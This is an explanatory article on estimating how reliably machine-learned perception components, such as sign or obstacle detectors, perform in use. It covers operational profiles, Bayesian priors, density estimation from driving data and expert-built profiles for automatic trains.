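# Estimating how reliably a machine learning perception component will work in use: operational profiles, expert priors and data

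## What an operational profile is and why a test score is not enough

A perception component is the part of an automated system that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. In a self-driving car, it takes camera images or laser scans and returns lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, each with a class and a position. In the aircraft braking system used as an example in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), the component has a much narrower job. It is a neural network that detects "No Entry" signs in video from a forward-facing camera while the aircraft taxis. Engineers now build most perception components by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a network until it labels most of a large set of example images correctly. They don't write rules for what a sign looks like, and they can't guarantee a correct label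 for every new image.

Reliability assessment estimates how often the component will fail in service. Engineering standards call an item reliable if it performs its function for a specified period under specified conditions. For a perception component, much of the difficulty is in specifying the conditions. An operational profile describes them as a probability distribution over the inputs or conditions the component will meet in use, such as how often it will encounter night driving, rain, or signs half hidden behind a parked truck.

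Pai points out that a trained network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so it returns the same answer to the same image every time. The element of chance comes from the images, whose mix depends on who runs the system, where and when. A failure rate such as one image in a thousand therefore describes the network and its use together. Zhao (2026) makes the same point about software in general in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*: two users can run the same program and face different probabilities of failure, because one of them often supplies inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does.

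### Two testers and one classifier

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and cats. It classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly. The supplier has promised a customer in Germany that the classifier will be right 90% of the time, and the customer hires two testers, who each pick 1,000 images.

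| Set of images | Dogs | Cats | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Photographs taken at random in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

One tester would accept the product and the other would reject it, though both counted correctly. The customer will see neither figure, because Germany has about three dogs for every four cats. The mix in use is therefore 3/7 dogs and 4/7 cats, and at that mix the product meets the promise by a small margin.

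The arithmetic behind the table is the identity on which every method in the later sections relies:

overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of (probability of the condition × failure rate in that condition)

For the German photographs this gives 3/7 × 15% + 4/7 × 5% = 9.3%. The first tester in effect used weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and the second used 0.9 and 0.1. The formula is the law of total probability, which holds for any set of conditions that do not overlap and together cover every case. In driving research, Salay and colleagues already use it to split a misperception rate over separate perception conditions, in work cited by Patel and Jung (2026) in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*.

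Either tester could also have used the identity to correct their score without collecting new images, by working out the failure rates for dogs and cats separately and weighting them by 3/7 and 4/7. Both corrected scores would have been near 90.7%. The first tester's would be less precise, though, because the failure rate for dogs gets nearly half the weight and is estimated from only 100 images. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, against 0.9 for 1,000 images in the German proportions. A tester with no images of dogs could not make the correction.

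A second problem, which matters more for road scenes than for pets, is that weighting corrects the mix of conditions but not the mix within each condition. Suppose that a third of German dogs are black, and that the 85% for dogs is an average of 75% for black dogs and 90% for the rest. A test set in which half the dogs are black would put the score for dogs at 82.5% and the weighted total at 89.6%, short of what was promised. Wiesbrock proposes splitting conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same for any sample from a given condition. He concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends splitting as finely as is practical.

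### Musa's operational profiles

The operational profile is older than machine learning's use in cars. John Musa, who managed software projects at Bell Labs in the 1970s, traces the concept in *The Operational Profile* (1996) to a textbook he wrote with Iannino and Okumoto in 1987. The usual reference is Musa (1993), *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, which calls the profile a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In practice it was a list of everything the software does, with a probability for each entry. Musa's running example, retold in the StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, is a call-forwarding service. Processing fax calls made up 17% of its use, so that operation received 85 of the 500 test cases.

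Musa wanted testing to resemble use, and a comparison by Zhao shows why. In a study of nine large IBM products, Adams found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A tester who counts bugs would prefer to remove the hundred rare faults, even though users would notice only the removal of the frequent one.

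Many perception test sets have the same weakness as a bug count because their makers deliberately collect hard cases. Zhao calls this debug testing, which looks for faults in order to remove them, and distinguishes it from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail under expected use. A score on hard cases is useful to a developer, but it is evidence of reliability in use only when someone relates the mix of cases in the test set to the operational profile. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that machine learning evaluation usually measures only task accuracy. It calls for datasets divided into scenarios, and for components that keep risk tolerable across a range of probability distributions over those scenarios.

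Musa was flexible about the source of the probabilities. The business side of a company often has usage data that its programmers have never seen, an earlier release may have left records, and failing that one can make a reasonable estimate. He thought a profile with errors was far better than none. That is fair for a telephone service, which has a finite set of operations and billing records, and where the profile mostly serves to divide up testing effort. A camera has no fixed set of operations, so somebody has to decide which conditions to distinguish before anyone can count them, and there are no existing records of how often conditions such as low sun on wet asphalt occur. How much an error in the profile matters also depends on how strict the claim is, as a calculation below shows.

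### Domain, deployment and profile

People who work on automated driving already describe conditions of use in detail through the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, quote the common definition from the SAE J3016 standard, which covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain road features. The domain sets limits on the conditions of use but, unlike an operational profile, doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. For example, a domain that includes motorways, by day or night, in anything up to moderate rain fits both a fleet in Seville and a fleet in Bergen, although the two will drive in very different amounts of rain.

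BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the target operational domain as the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment, some of which may lie outside the design domain. Each condition occurs with some frequency, but nobody knows these frequencies exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) starts from the point that engineers can count what is in their own test set but can only infer the true distribution from limited and possibly biased observations.

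Their numerical example describes driving by five factors with two levels each: clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speed up to 50 or above. This gives 2⁵ = 32 conditions. A design domain only specifies whether each condition is included, while an operational profile gives each one a probability, with the 32 probabilities adding up to one. These can't be calculated from the separate probabilities of the five factors, because traffic depends on the time of day and speed depends on the road. Standards work is also moving towards frequencies. ASAM, which publishes formats for driving simulation and testing, intends its OpenODD specification to let engineers quantify how often particular attribute values occur. Wiesbrock's own proposal, discussed in the section on automatic trains, attaches probabilities to a formal catalogue of the domain.

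### Pixels and described conditions

The network receives pixels, not a description such as "adverse weather, urban, night". Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish two distributions. The first is over properties of the world that people can name, such as weather, road features and traffic participants. The second is over sensor data, and it depends on the first because rain, for example, changes what the camera records.

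A profile over pixels is more exact than a profile over named conditions, but harder to work with. Even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to list with their frequencies. A profile over named conditions can fit on a page, but it leaves out any condition its authors did not think to name. The two profiles can also change separately. An ageing camera lens alters the pixels while the share of rainy nights stays the same. In other cases, the world itself changes. When electric scooters appeared on the streets, detectors with no scooters in their training data would generally classify the riders as pedestrians.

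The quantity that most of the later methods estimate uses the finer of the two descriptions. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the probability of misclassification per input as

λ = ∫ I(x) · OP(x) dx

where x is an input, OP(x) is the density that the operational profile assigns to it, and I(x) is 1 if the component misclassifies x and 0 if it does not. In words, λ is the chance that the component misclassifies the next input from the profile, or the share of failures in an endless run of independent inputs. Where inputs come in discrete kinds, the integral becomes a sum, and Pai gives it in that form.

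The density of an image is OP(x) = Σ P(k) · OP(x | k), the probability of each condition times the density of the image within that condition, summed over the conditions. Substituting this into the integral for λ gives the weighted sum λ = Σ P(k) · f(k), where f(k) = ∫ I(x) · OP(x | k) dx is the failure rate within condition k. As with the black dogs, each f(k) depends on the mix of images within its condition, so a rate measured on one collection of rainy nights carries over to another only if the nights are alike in the ways that affect whether the network fails.

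Calculating λ also requires deciding what I(x) = 1 means. This is easy when classifying a photograph of a dog, but object detection requires a convention. Patel and Jung, who study the detection of cars in laser scans, count a predicted box as correct if its overlap with an annotated car (the shared volume divided by the combined volume) is at least half. A car that the detector misses is another type of failure and needs its own count. Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure times severity, and the profile supplies only the exposure.

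### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a component must misclassify at most one input in 10,000, so the limit is p = 0.0001, and a tester runs n inputs and finds no failures. How large must n be?

If the true rate were exactly p, a single input would pass with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs would all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would be rarer still. The tester wants a clean run to be an unlikely accident for any component that breaks the limit, and the usual threshold is 5%. So the requirement is (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

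n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is −2.996. For small p the denominator is close to −p, so a rule of thumb is n ≈ 3/p. With p = 0.0001 the exact answer is 29,956, or about 30,000 inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figure in a table for conventional software, and 46,000 for 99% confidence. A single failure during the test raises the 95% figure to about 47,000. For much rarer failures, the required number of inputs soon exceeds what anyone can test, a problem discussed further in the section on a driving-safety monitor.

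The derivation multiplied the probabilities, which is valid only for independent inputs. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces thirty thousand images in under 17 minutes, but those images are not independent. They come from one drive on one road in the same weather, and if the detector misses a van in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. When Patel and Jung counted recorded sequences instead of frames as independent units, neither KITTI nor nuScenes, two standard driving datasets, contained enough sequences to show that their detector met any of the limits they had set.

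The test inputs must also come from the profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution in future use be identical to the one in the test, "Not merely similar; but identical". They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular input switches on and in which the normal function fails. The test records contain no such input, so a clean history is worthless as a guide when a new user sends it now and then. No one can meet this standard with camera images, but the weighted sum helps to estimate the effect of a mismatch. Suppose the test set lacks a condition that makes up one input in a thousand in service, and the detector fails half the time in that condition. This adds 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 to the overall failure rate, which is five times the limit that the 30,000 clean tests were meant to establish. Musa's tolerance for rough profiles does not extend to claims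 of such a low failure rate.

### Bayes' rule and the two things an expert can know

The 5% in the derivation is a statement about tests: a component that breaks the limit would pass at most one such test in twenty. Ladkin and Littlewood gloss the matching 95% as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. Many engineers read it that way, but the reading needs an extra ingredient, a belief about the failure rate from before the test. Bayes' rule is the recipe for combining the two:

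P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

Bayes' rule combines the belief held before seeing the data, called the prior, with the data to give an updated belief, called the posterior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the rule with a coin. Someone who thinks the coin is probably close to fair expresses this as a Beta(3, 3) distribution, a curve over the possible chances of heads that peaks at one half. The two parameters behave like counts, so this prior has the weight of six earlier tosses, three of them heads. This weight is called the prior strength. Twelve real tosses then give five heads and seven tails. With a Beta prior, applying Bayes' rule means adding these counts to the parameters, so the posterior is Beta(8, 10), with a mean of 8/18, or 0.44. Because of the prior, this is slightly closer to one half than the raw proportion of 5/12, or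 0.42. After 1,200 tosses with 500 heads, the same prior would hardly change the result.

The same reasoning applies to a failure rate as to the coin. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. It estimates a detector's failure probability as the mean of the posterior, (failures + 1) / (tests + 2). After 29,956 tests without a failure, the estimate is about one in 30,000. The posterior probability that the true rate exceeds 0.0001 is just below 5%, so with this prior it is correct to say that there is about a 19-in-20 chance that the true rate is no higher than 0.0001.

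The number of tests needed depends on the prior. An expert who is confident in the detector might start from Beta(1, 20,000), which credits it with almost 20,000 failure-free tests that nobody ran. About 10,000 real failure-free tests are then enough to reach the same conclusion. This saves a lot of testing if the expert's confidence is well founded, but otherwise two thirds of the evidence is unsupported opinion.

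So far the expert has held a belief about how often the component fails. The weighted sum also contains the probability of each condition, which is unknown too, and an expert can hold a prior about that as well. In the coin example, let heads stand for night and tails for day. Suppose an expert expects about half of all inputs to come at night and gives that belief the weight of six observations. If the expert then finds five night images among twelve from the log, the estimate becomes 0.44, as before. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with teams of language models rather than cameras, uses one set of priors for each agent's failure probability in each class of task and another for the frequencies of those classes.

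It is useful to estimate how often a condition occurs separately from how often the detector fails in it, because "rain is a problem for this detector" can mean that rain is common or that the detector often fails in rain. Rain may make up 20% of the inputs with a failure rate of 1%, or 2% of the inputs with a failure rate of 10%. Either case adds 0.002 to the overall probability of failure. A weather archive is enough to check how often it rains, but checking the failure rate requires someone to label rainy images and compare the labels with the detector's output. Fleet operators or meteorologists can help estimate the first number, and the engineers who trained the network can help with the second. The two estimates also go out of date for different reasons. Retraining the network invalidates earlier estimates of its failure rates but doesn't change how often it rains. If the fleet moves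 from Seville to Bergen, it needs a new profile, but the failure rates still apply as long as rain looks similar to the camera in both cities.

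## Recorded driving and flight data: fitting a profile from samples alone

A fleet that moves to Bergen can build its new profile from recordings of its own driving there, without asking an expert. Counting is enough for a condition such as night. If 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen trips took place at night, the estimate is 20%, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Counting works less well for speed, distance or the height of the sun, which vary continuously. An engineer can divide each range into levels, but the result depends on where the boundaries are, and a level without recordings gets a probability of zero even if the levels on both sides have many.

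### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation needs no cuts. It places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. For n data points x₁, …, xₙ with d variables each, Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, writes the estimated density at x as

p(x) = 1/(n hᵈ) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

where K is the shape of the bump, usually the bell curve of the normal distribution, and h is the bandwidth, which sets its width. Each bump contributes a probability of 1/n, so the total is one. The choice of shape makes little difference to the overall fit, but the choice of bandwidth matters a great deal.

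Take a car that has recorded six time gaps to the vehicle ahead: 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 2.4 and 2.6 seconds. With a bandwidth of 0.2 seconds, the estimated density is 0.94 per second at a gap of 1.1 seconds, where several bumps overlap, and 0.02 at 1.8 seconds, between the two clusters. None of the six gaps is below half a second, where a late detection would be most dangerous, but the tails of the bell curves reach that far. The probability they put there depends heavily on the bandwidth:

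| Bandwidth | Estimated probability of a gap below 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.02% |
| 0.2 seconds | 1.2% |
| 0.4 seconds | 7.0% |

With a bandwidth of 0.4 seconds, the estimate also assigns 0.5% of the probability to negative gaps, which are impossible. A much smaller bandwidth would produce a spike at each recorded value and leave almost no probability between them.

Chen splits the error into a bias, which grows with h², and random variation, which grows as n hᵈ shrinks. The typical error is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), and it then falls in proportion to n^(−2/(d+4)). Halving the error takes about 6 times as much data with one variable, 16 times with four and 128 times with ten. In practice, engineers set h with a formula such as Scott's rule, which uses the spread and number of the data points, or by leave-one-out cross-validation. In cross-validation,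 they remove each point in turn and choose the h at which the remaining points best predict the missing one.

These criteria favour a good fit where most of the data lie, but a safety estimate often depends on the fit where data are sparse. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, used 2,916 recordings of a vehicle cutting in on German motorways. They described each cut-in by the speeds of the two vehicles, the sideways speed of the one changing lanes and the distance between them. They fitted a density p(x) to these four variables and simulated a benchmark driver model's response to cut-ins drawn from it. They then estimated ∫ R(x) p(x) dx, where R(x) is 1 if the simulation ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. This is the earlier integral for λ with collisions in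 place of misclassifications. Because collisions are rare, they also sampled dangerous cut-ins more often than they occur under p(x) and weighted the results to compensate.

They fitted p(x) with kernel density estimation and with normalizing flows, in which a neural network learns to stretch and bend a normal distribution until it resembles the data. The flows predicted held-back recordings better overall. On the most extreme recordings, the kernel estimate did better with up to 40% of the data, and the two did about equally well with more. Even so, the estimated collision probability was roughly 40 times higher with the kernel estimate. The kernel-based probability also rose when they used fewer recordings, because less data leads to a wider bandwidth and fatter tails. Nobody knows the true collision probability, so we can't tell from this comparison which estimate is closer.

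Too wide a bandwidth errs on the side of caution in this case, because the collisions lie at the edge of the data. If a detector failed in a narrow but common condition, such as one sun angle on a commuter route, the same error would move probability away from the failures and make the detector look more reliable than it is.

### Copulas and mixture models

A profile over several variables also has to describe which values occur together. Suppose that 10% of driving is in heavy rain and 10% is on slippery roads. The two conditions would coincide in 1% of driving if they were independent, but in 8% if 80% of slippery driving happened in heavy rain. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW validated a system for motorway traffic jams, warns against treating rain and road friction as independent. Rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle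 and lengthens the braking distance, so assuming independence can understate the risk.

Kernel density estimation in several dimensions captures such dependence, but at the cost in data described above. A copula splits the work into two easier tasks. The engineer first fits a distribution to each variable on its own, called its marginal distribution, and then replaces every value with the share of that distribution lying below it. In BMW's worked example, a value of 2.45 becomes 0.347, because about 35% of the fitted distribution is lower. After this step each variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any pattern left in the joint data is dependence. The copula describes that pattern. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, guarantees that any joint distribution can be split in this way. For densities it gives

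f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) · … · f_d(x_d) · c(u₁, …, u_d)

where fⱼ is the density of variable j on its own, uⱼ is the transformed value, and c is the copula density. If the variables are independent, c equals 1 everywhere. In the rain example, it averages 8 over the corner where heavy rain and slippery roads meet.

The simplest common choice, the Gaussian copula, needs only one correlation for each pair of variables. BMW's example fits a Gaussian copula to four variables that describe another vehicle intruding into the lane. The correlation is 0.24 between the intruder's sideways offset and the depth of its intrusion, and −0.01 between its angle and the speed of the BMW. The engineers fit cars (72% of the intruders) and trucks (28%) separately because the two may behave differently. A single Gaussian copula assumes that as one variable rises, another tends either to rise or to fall across its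 whole range, so it cannot represent several distinct clusters of behaviour.

A Gaussian mixture model adds up a few broad normal distributions, each with its own centre, spread and orientation. Because these components are few and smooth, they blur sharp peaks and edges in the individual variables. A Gaussian mixture copula model takes only the dependence between the variables from the mixture, so the engineer can fit each variable's distribution separately.

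Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, compared the three on data from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. They used 13,613,530 records of a car following a vehicle that brakes hard, each with four variables: speed, time gap, sideways offset and the other vehicle's deceleration. They also used 4,111,855 records, with five variables, of a similar deceleration scenario from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. In the copula models, they fitted each variable separately by kernel density estimation with Scott's rule. They gave the mixture copula four components and the plain mixture ten or twelve, so that both took about the same computing time.

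| Model | Emergency braking: log-likelihood | Emergency braking: Sinkhorn distance | Deceleration: log-likelihood | Deceleration: Sinkhorn distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | −7.17 | 0.511 | −12.03 | 11.8 |
| Gaussian mixture | −6.86 | 0.542 | −9.37 | 1.65 |
| Gaussian mixture copula | −6.79 | 0.436 | −9.62 | 1.69 |

The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the density that a model gives to the records, so higher is better. The Sinkhorn distance approximates the least effort needed to move points drawn from the model onto the recorded points, so lower is better. On the deceleration data, the mixture gives a typical record about 14 times the density that the Gaussian copula does. The mixture and the mixture copula are much closer, and each does better on one dataset. Common situations dominate both measures. As the TNO comparison showed, models that fit most of the data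 reasonably well can still differ greatly on rare events.

A bigger limitation is that the cars sent a report only when their assistance systems detected a critical situation and the customer had agreed to share data. The fitted distribution therefore describes critical situations, not driving in general. Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that validation needs only the critical situations, and that one could multiply the distribution by the overall probability of a critical situation. That is reasonable if the systems report every critical situation, or at least an unbiased sample. For a perception component, it is doubtful that they do, because the reports depend on the car's own sensors, and a vehicle that the sensors miss may leave no record.

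Suppose the systems report 90% of critical situations by day but only 45% at night, and the resulting log is 80% day and 20% night. The true shares are then 67% day and 33% night. With 13.6 million independent records, the 20% estimate for night would have a standard error of 0.01 percentage points and still be 13 points too low. An engineer who knows the two reporting rates can correct the mix by dividing each share by its rate, but the rates have to come from outside the log. This correction can't recover a condition whose reporting rate is zero, because the log contains no records of it.

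### Ten variables give 9,765,625 conditions

The Mercedes-Benz datasets have four and five variables, but describing a road scene takes more. Ten variables with five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 conditions. A million records can fill at most a million of them, which leaves about 90% empty. In practice, many records share the same common conditions, so more than 90% of conditions are empty.

Many empty conditions, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, are harmless because they hardly ever occur. The important quantity is the total probability of all the empty conditions. The Good–Turing estimator, published in 1953, estimates this as the number of conditions recorded exactly once divided by the number of records. If one record is removed at random, the chance that its condition is missing from the rest equals the share of records whose condition appears only once. A new record has nearly the same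 chance of having a condition missing from the archive. If 50,000 conditions appear once among a million records, about 5% of future inputs will come from conditions that the archive doesn't contain.

The failure rate in those conditions could be anything from 0 to 1, so they could add as much as 0.05 to λ. To keep that contribution below the earlier limit of 0.0001 without assuming anything about the unseen conditions, the archive would need fewer than 100 conditions that appear only once.

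The answer also depends on how finely the conditions are described. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to conditions with too few records for reliable learning or testing. The researchers used 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Dividing the recordings by activity gave 14 conditions. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and also adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement increased the total probability of the thinly covered conditions. With a still finer description of wearable-sensor data, about 95% of the probability lay in conditions with fewer than five recordings. Following Wiesbrock's advice to split conditions finely therefore leaves more of them with too little data to measure a failure rate.

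Good–Turing estimation assumes that records are independent. Treating each video frame as a record makes coverage look better than it is, because few conditions appear in only one frame. Counting trips is safer. However, a tester who checks the estimate after every trip may stop when it happens to be low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the probability of meeting an unseen condition that remains valid under such repeated checking.

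Smoothing can fill some of the gaps. Recordings at 40 and 60 km/h are evidence about driving at 50, but smoothing needs nearby records, and these become scarce as the number of variables grows. If a million records are spread evenly over ten variables, a box must cover 40% of the range of every variable to contain 100 of them on average. A box that wide may well include both good and adverse weather. Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021) ran simulations with 100,000 records in *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, and their kernel method performed poorly above five dimensions unless only some of the variables mattered. *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (2024) gives the general rule that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Images have thousands of dimensions, so the robot studies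 in a later section first compress them into a latent space.

A Gaussian copula handles ten variables better, since it needs only 45 correlations. By extrapolating from pairs of variables, it can give a sensible-looking probability to a combination of rain, night and heavy traffic that nobody has recorded, but the records offer little check on that probability. No choice of bandwidth or copula can account for electric scooters if the recordings predate them. An expert can anticipate them, and the section on road-driving conditions uses Dirichlet priors to give unrecorded conditions a starting probability.

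### Limits of use from collision-avoidance data

A less ambitious use of recordings is to estimate which conditions belong to the operational design domain, without estimating how often they occur. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this with a relative of kernel density estimation. They place a bump αᵢ(x) of height 1 on each recorded state and combine the bumps into an "affinity" between 0 and 1:

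α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

A state is inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. Engineers can also list states they know are outside it, and the algorithm narrows the most influential bumps until the affinity at those states is low enough.

Christensen and colleagues first ran a Monte Carlo check on a domain they had defined themselves, a square with one corner cut off. They fitted the profile to between 3 and 10,000 states drawn from the domain and tested it on 100,000 other points. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every inside point ranks above every outside one, was 0.73 with 5 states, 0.95 with 50 and 0.999 with 10,000. But the region kept growing as states were added, because the tails of the bumps added up. At a threshold of 0.5, it eventually reached 3.4 units beyond the true boundary of a square 10 units wide. Making the bumps narrower as the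 records become denser cut this to 0.1 units. The correction worked less well in five dimensions, where the region fitted to 1,000 states wrongly included 86% of the outside test points at the same threshold. Such cases need a threshold much closer to 1, which the researchers set using held-out records.

Their real application is ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers have built neural networks to replace its large decision tables, with separate networks for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. The inputs are a few numbers, such as relative altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest, so they are simpler than camera images. Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 observed states for the vertical network and 385,925 for the horizontal one. They compared the results with the known design domains, using a million test points for each network.

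More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the vertical domain belonged there, compared with 79% of all test points. However, at the calibrated threshold it found only 59% of the points that belonged inside, and only 46% for the horizontal network. Large parts of the known domains contain no recorded states. Random subsets of 5,000 vertical states did about as well as all 622,110 at the lowest threshold, which suggests that more records from the same source would add little.

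The kernel method largely avoided filling in a hole in the data. The researchers removed all vertical states within 300 feet of altitude and 8 seconds of the closest approach, then tested points from that region. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses the remaining states, wrongly included 55% of these points. The kernel method wrongly included 4%, or 0.6% when it was also given the removed states as examples of what lies outside.

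The result gives limits of use but not the frequency of each state. Before placing the bumps, the algorithm merges records that are identical to within the resolution of the instruments. It keeps the number of visits for documentation only, so a state visited 10,000 times has no more influence on the domain than a state visited once. That makes sense for limits, since a rare but legitimate state belongs inside them. But an affinity of 0.99 is not a probability, and rescaling the affinities to add up to one would give nearly equal weight to every state in the domain. To get a profile, an engineer has to fit a density to the original records, including repeats. Even then, the frequencies are meaningful only if the records come from ordinary operation, because states collected in experiments reflect what the experimenters chose to try.

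Aviation does have models with frequencies. According to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), engineers test collision avoidance systems on encounter models, which describe how aircraft behave when they come close to one another. The models used for ACAS X were built from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. The version for manned aircraft drew on almost 400,000 encounters, according to *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019).

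Each model typically consists of two Bayesian networks, one for the initial positions and speeds and one for the changes from one moment to the next. In each network, a variable depends directly on only a few others. If each of ten variables with five levels depends on at most two others, the network needs at most 824 probabilities instead of nearly ten million. If the omitted dependencies are negligible, engineers can then draw encounters from the model at realistic frequencies and estimate the probability of a near miss.

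Air taxis do not fly yet, so there are no radar recordings of them. The 2019 paper instead builds its encounter model from experts' stated preferences.

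## Automatic trains: building a profile from expert statements

Experts can also state the frequencies themselves. Wiesbrock's September 2026 report develops a method for this, using the example of a detector for obstacles in front of an automatic train. People who know the railway state how often each kind of weather, track and signal occurs and how these occur together, and an algorithm turns their statements into an operational profile. The experts judge only which inputs will occur, and testing measures how often the detector fails on them.

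### From an ontology to a profile

The method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can appear in a domain, their properties and their possible values. Wiesbrock's railway ontology covers the weather, the track, crossing roads, signals, stations, woods, trains and cars. A track, for example, belongs to an urban, regional, freight or high-speed line and has three to seven sections. Each section has a length, a degree of curvature and a bend to the left or right. The car industry uses ontologies too. In *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, Herrmann, Witt and colleagues regard a detailed description of the input domain as the basis of a safety strategy for neural networks in cars.

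The values of a property must not overlap, and together they must cover every case. Every situation then falls under exactly one combination of values, so the ontology divides the domain into conditions. Wiesbrock's sample table of four sun positions, five temperature ranges and four wind strengths gives 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 conditions. A section of track, with five classes of length and five of curvature, can take 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 forms, so a track of three to seven sections can take about 800 billion forms.

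A "probabilistically extended ontology", or PEON, is an ontology with a probability for every condition, which makes it an operational profile over named conditions. An ontology alone can show whether a dataset is complete but not whether it is representative, as Wiesbrock and Grossmann point out in *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies a basis for systematic testing of ML-based systems*.

### Separate distributions and a rule of dependence

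Nobody can write down 800 billion probabilities. A Bayesian network, like those in the aircraft encounter models, needs far fewer, but it still needs a conditional probability table for every variable. If temperature has five classes and depends on season (four values) and time of day (seven values), its table has 4 × 7 × 5 = 140 entries. An engineer who later splits the "cold" class in two has to revise that table and every other table that refers to temperature.

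Experts rarely know these conditional probabilities. Wiesbrock notes that the available weather data show how often it snows and how often the temperature is below −3 °C, but not how often both happen at once. He therefore asks for two things that are easier to obtain.

One kind of expert statement gives the marginal distribution of each variable. A weather service can supply the frequency of rain or fog, and a railway institute can supply the mix of lines. Each season gets a probability of 0.25. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, so a few parameters can replace a table of probabilities.

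The other ingredient is a rule about how two variables depend on each other. It can be logical, such as "no snow when it is warm or hot", or describe a tendency, such as "faster lines have longer and straighter sections". The track model needs only 21 probabilities: four for the type of line, five each for length, curvature and number of sections, and two for direction. Two rules link length and curvature to the type of line.

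### Winter and snow

Suppose winter has a probability of 0.25 and snow 0.05. If *a* is the probability of snow in winter, the marginal distributions fix everything else:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | a | 0.25 − a | 0.25 |
| Rest of the year | 0.05 − a | 0.70 + a | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

Any value of *a* from 0 to 0.05 gives a valid table, called a coupling of the two distributions. If season and snow were independent, *a* would be 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, and snow would be as common in July as in January. The rule "snow falls only in winter" sets the probability of snow in other seasons to 0, so *a* must be 0.05, four times the value under independence. Snow then appears in 20% of winter inputs instead of 5%.

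This example left one number open, but two variables with m and n values generally leave (m − 1)(n − 1) open, which makes 12 for five temperatures and four wind strengths. Wiesbrock finds these numbers with optimal transport, which he explains using bakeries that produce fixed numbers of loaves and shops that sell fixed numbers. A delivery plan is a table whose row totals match the bakeries' output and whose column totals match the shops' sales, so it is a coupling. Optimal transport finds the plan with the lowest total transport cost.

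For a profile, the cost measures how badly a combination fits the rule. Wiesbrock's cost for a logical rule is 1 for snow outside winter and for winter without snow, and 0 for the other two cells. The total is (0.05 − a) + (0.25 − a) = 0.30 − 2a, which is lowest at a = 0.05. A table this small can be solved by hand, but larger ones need an algorithm.

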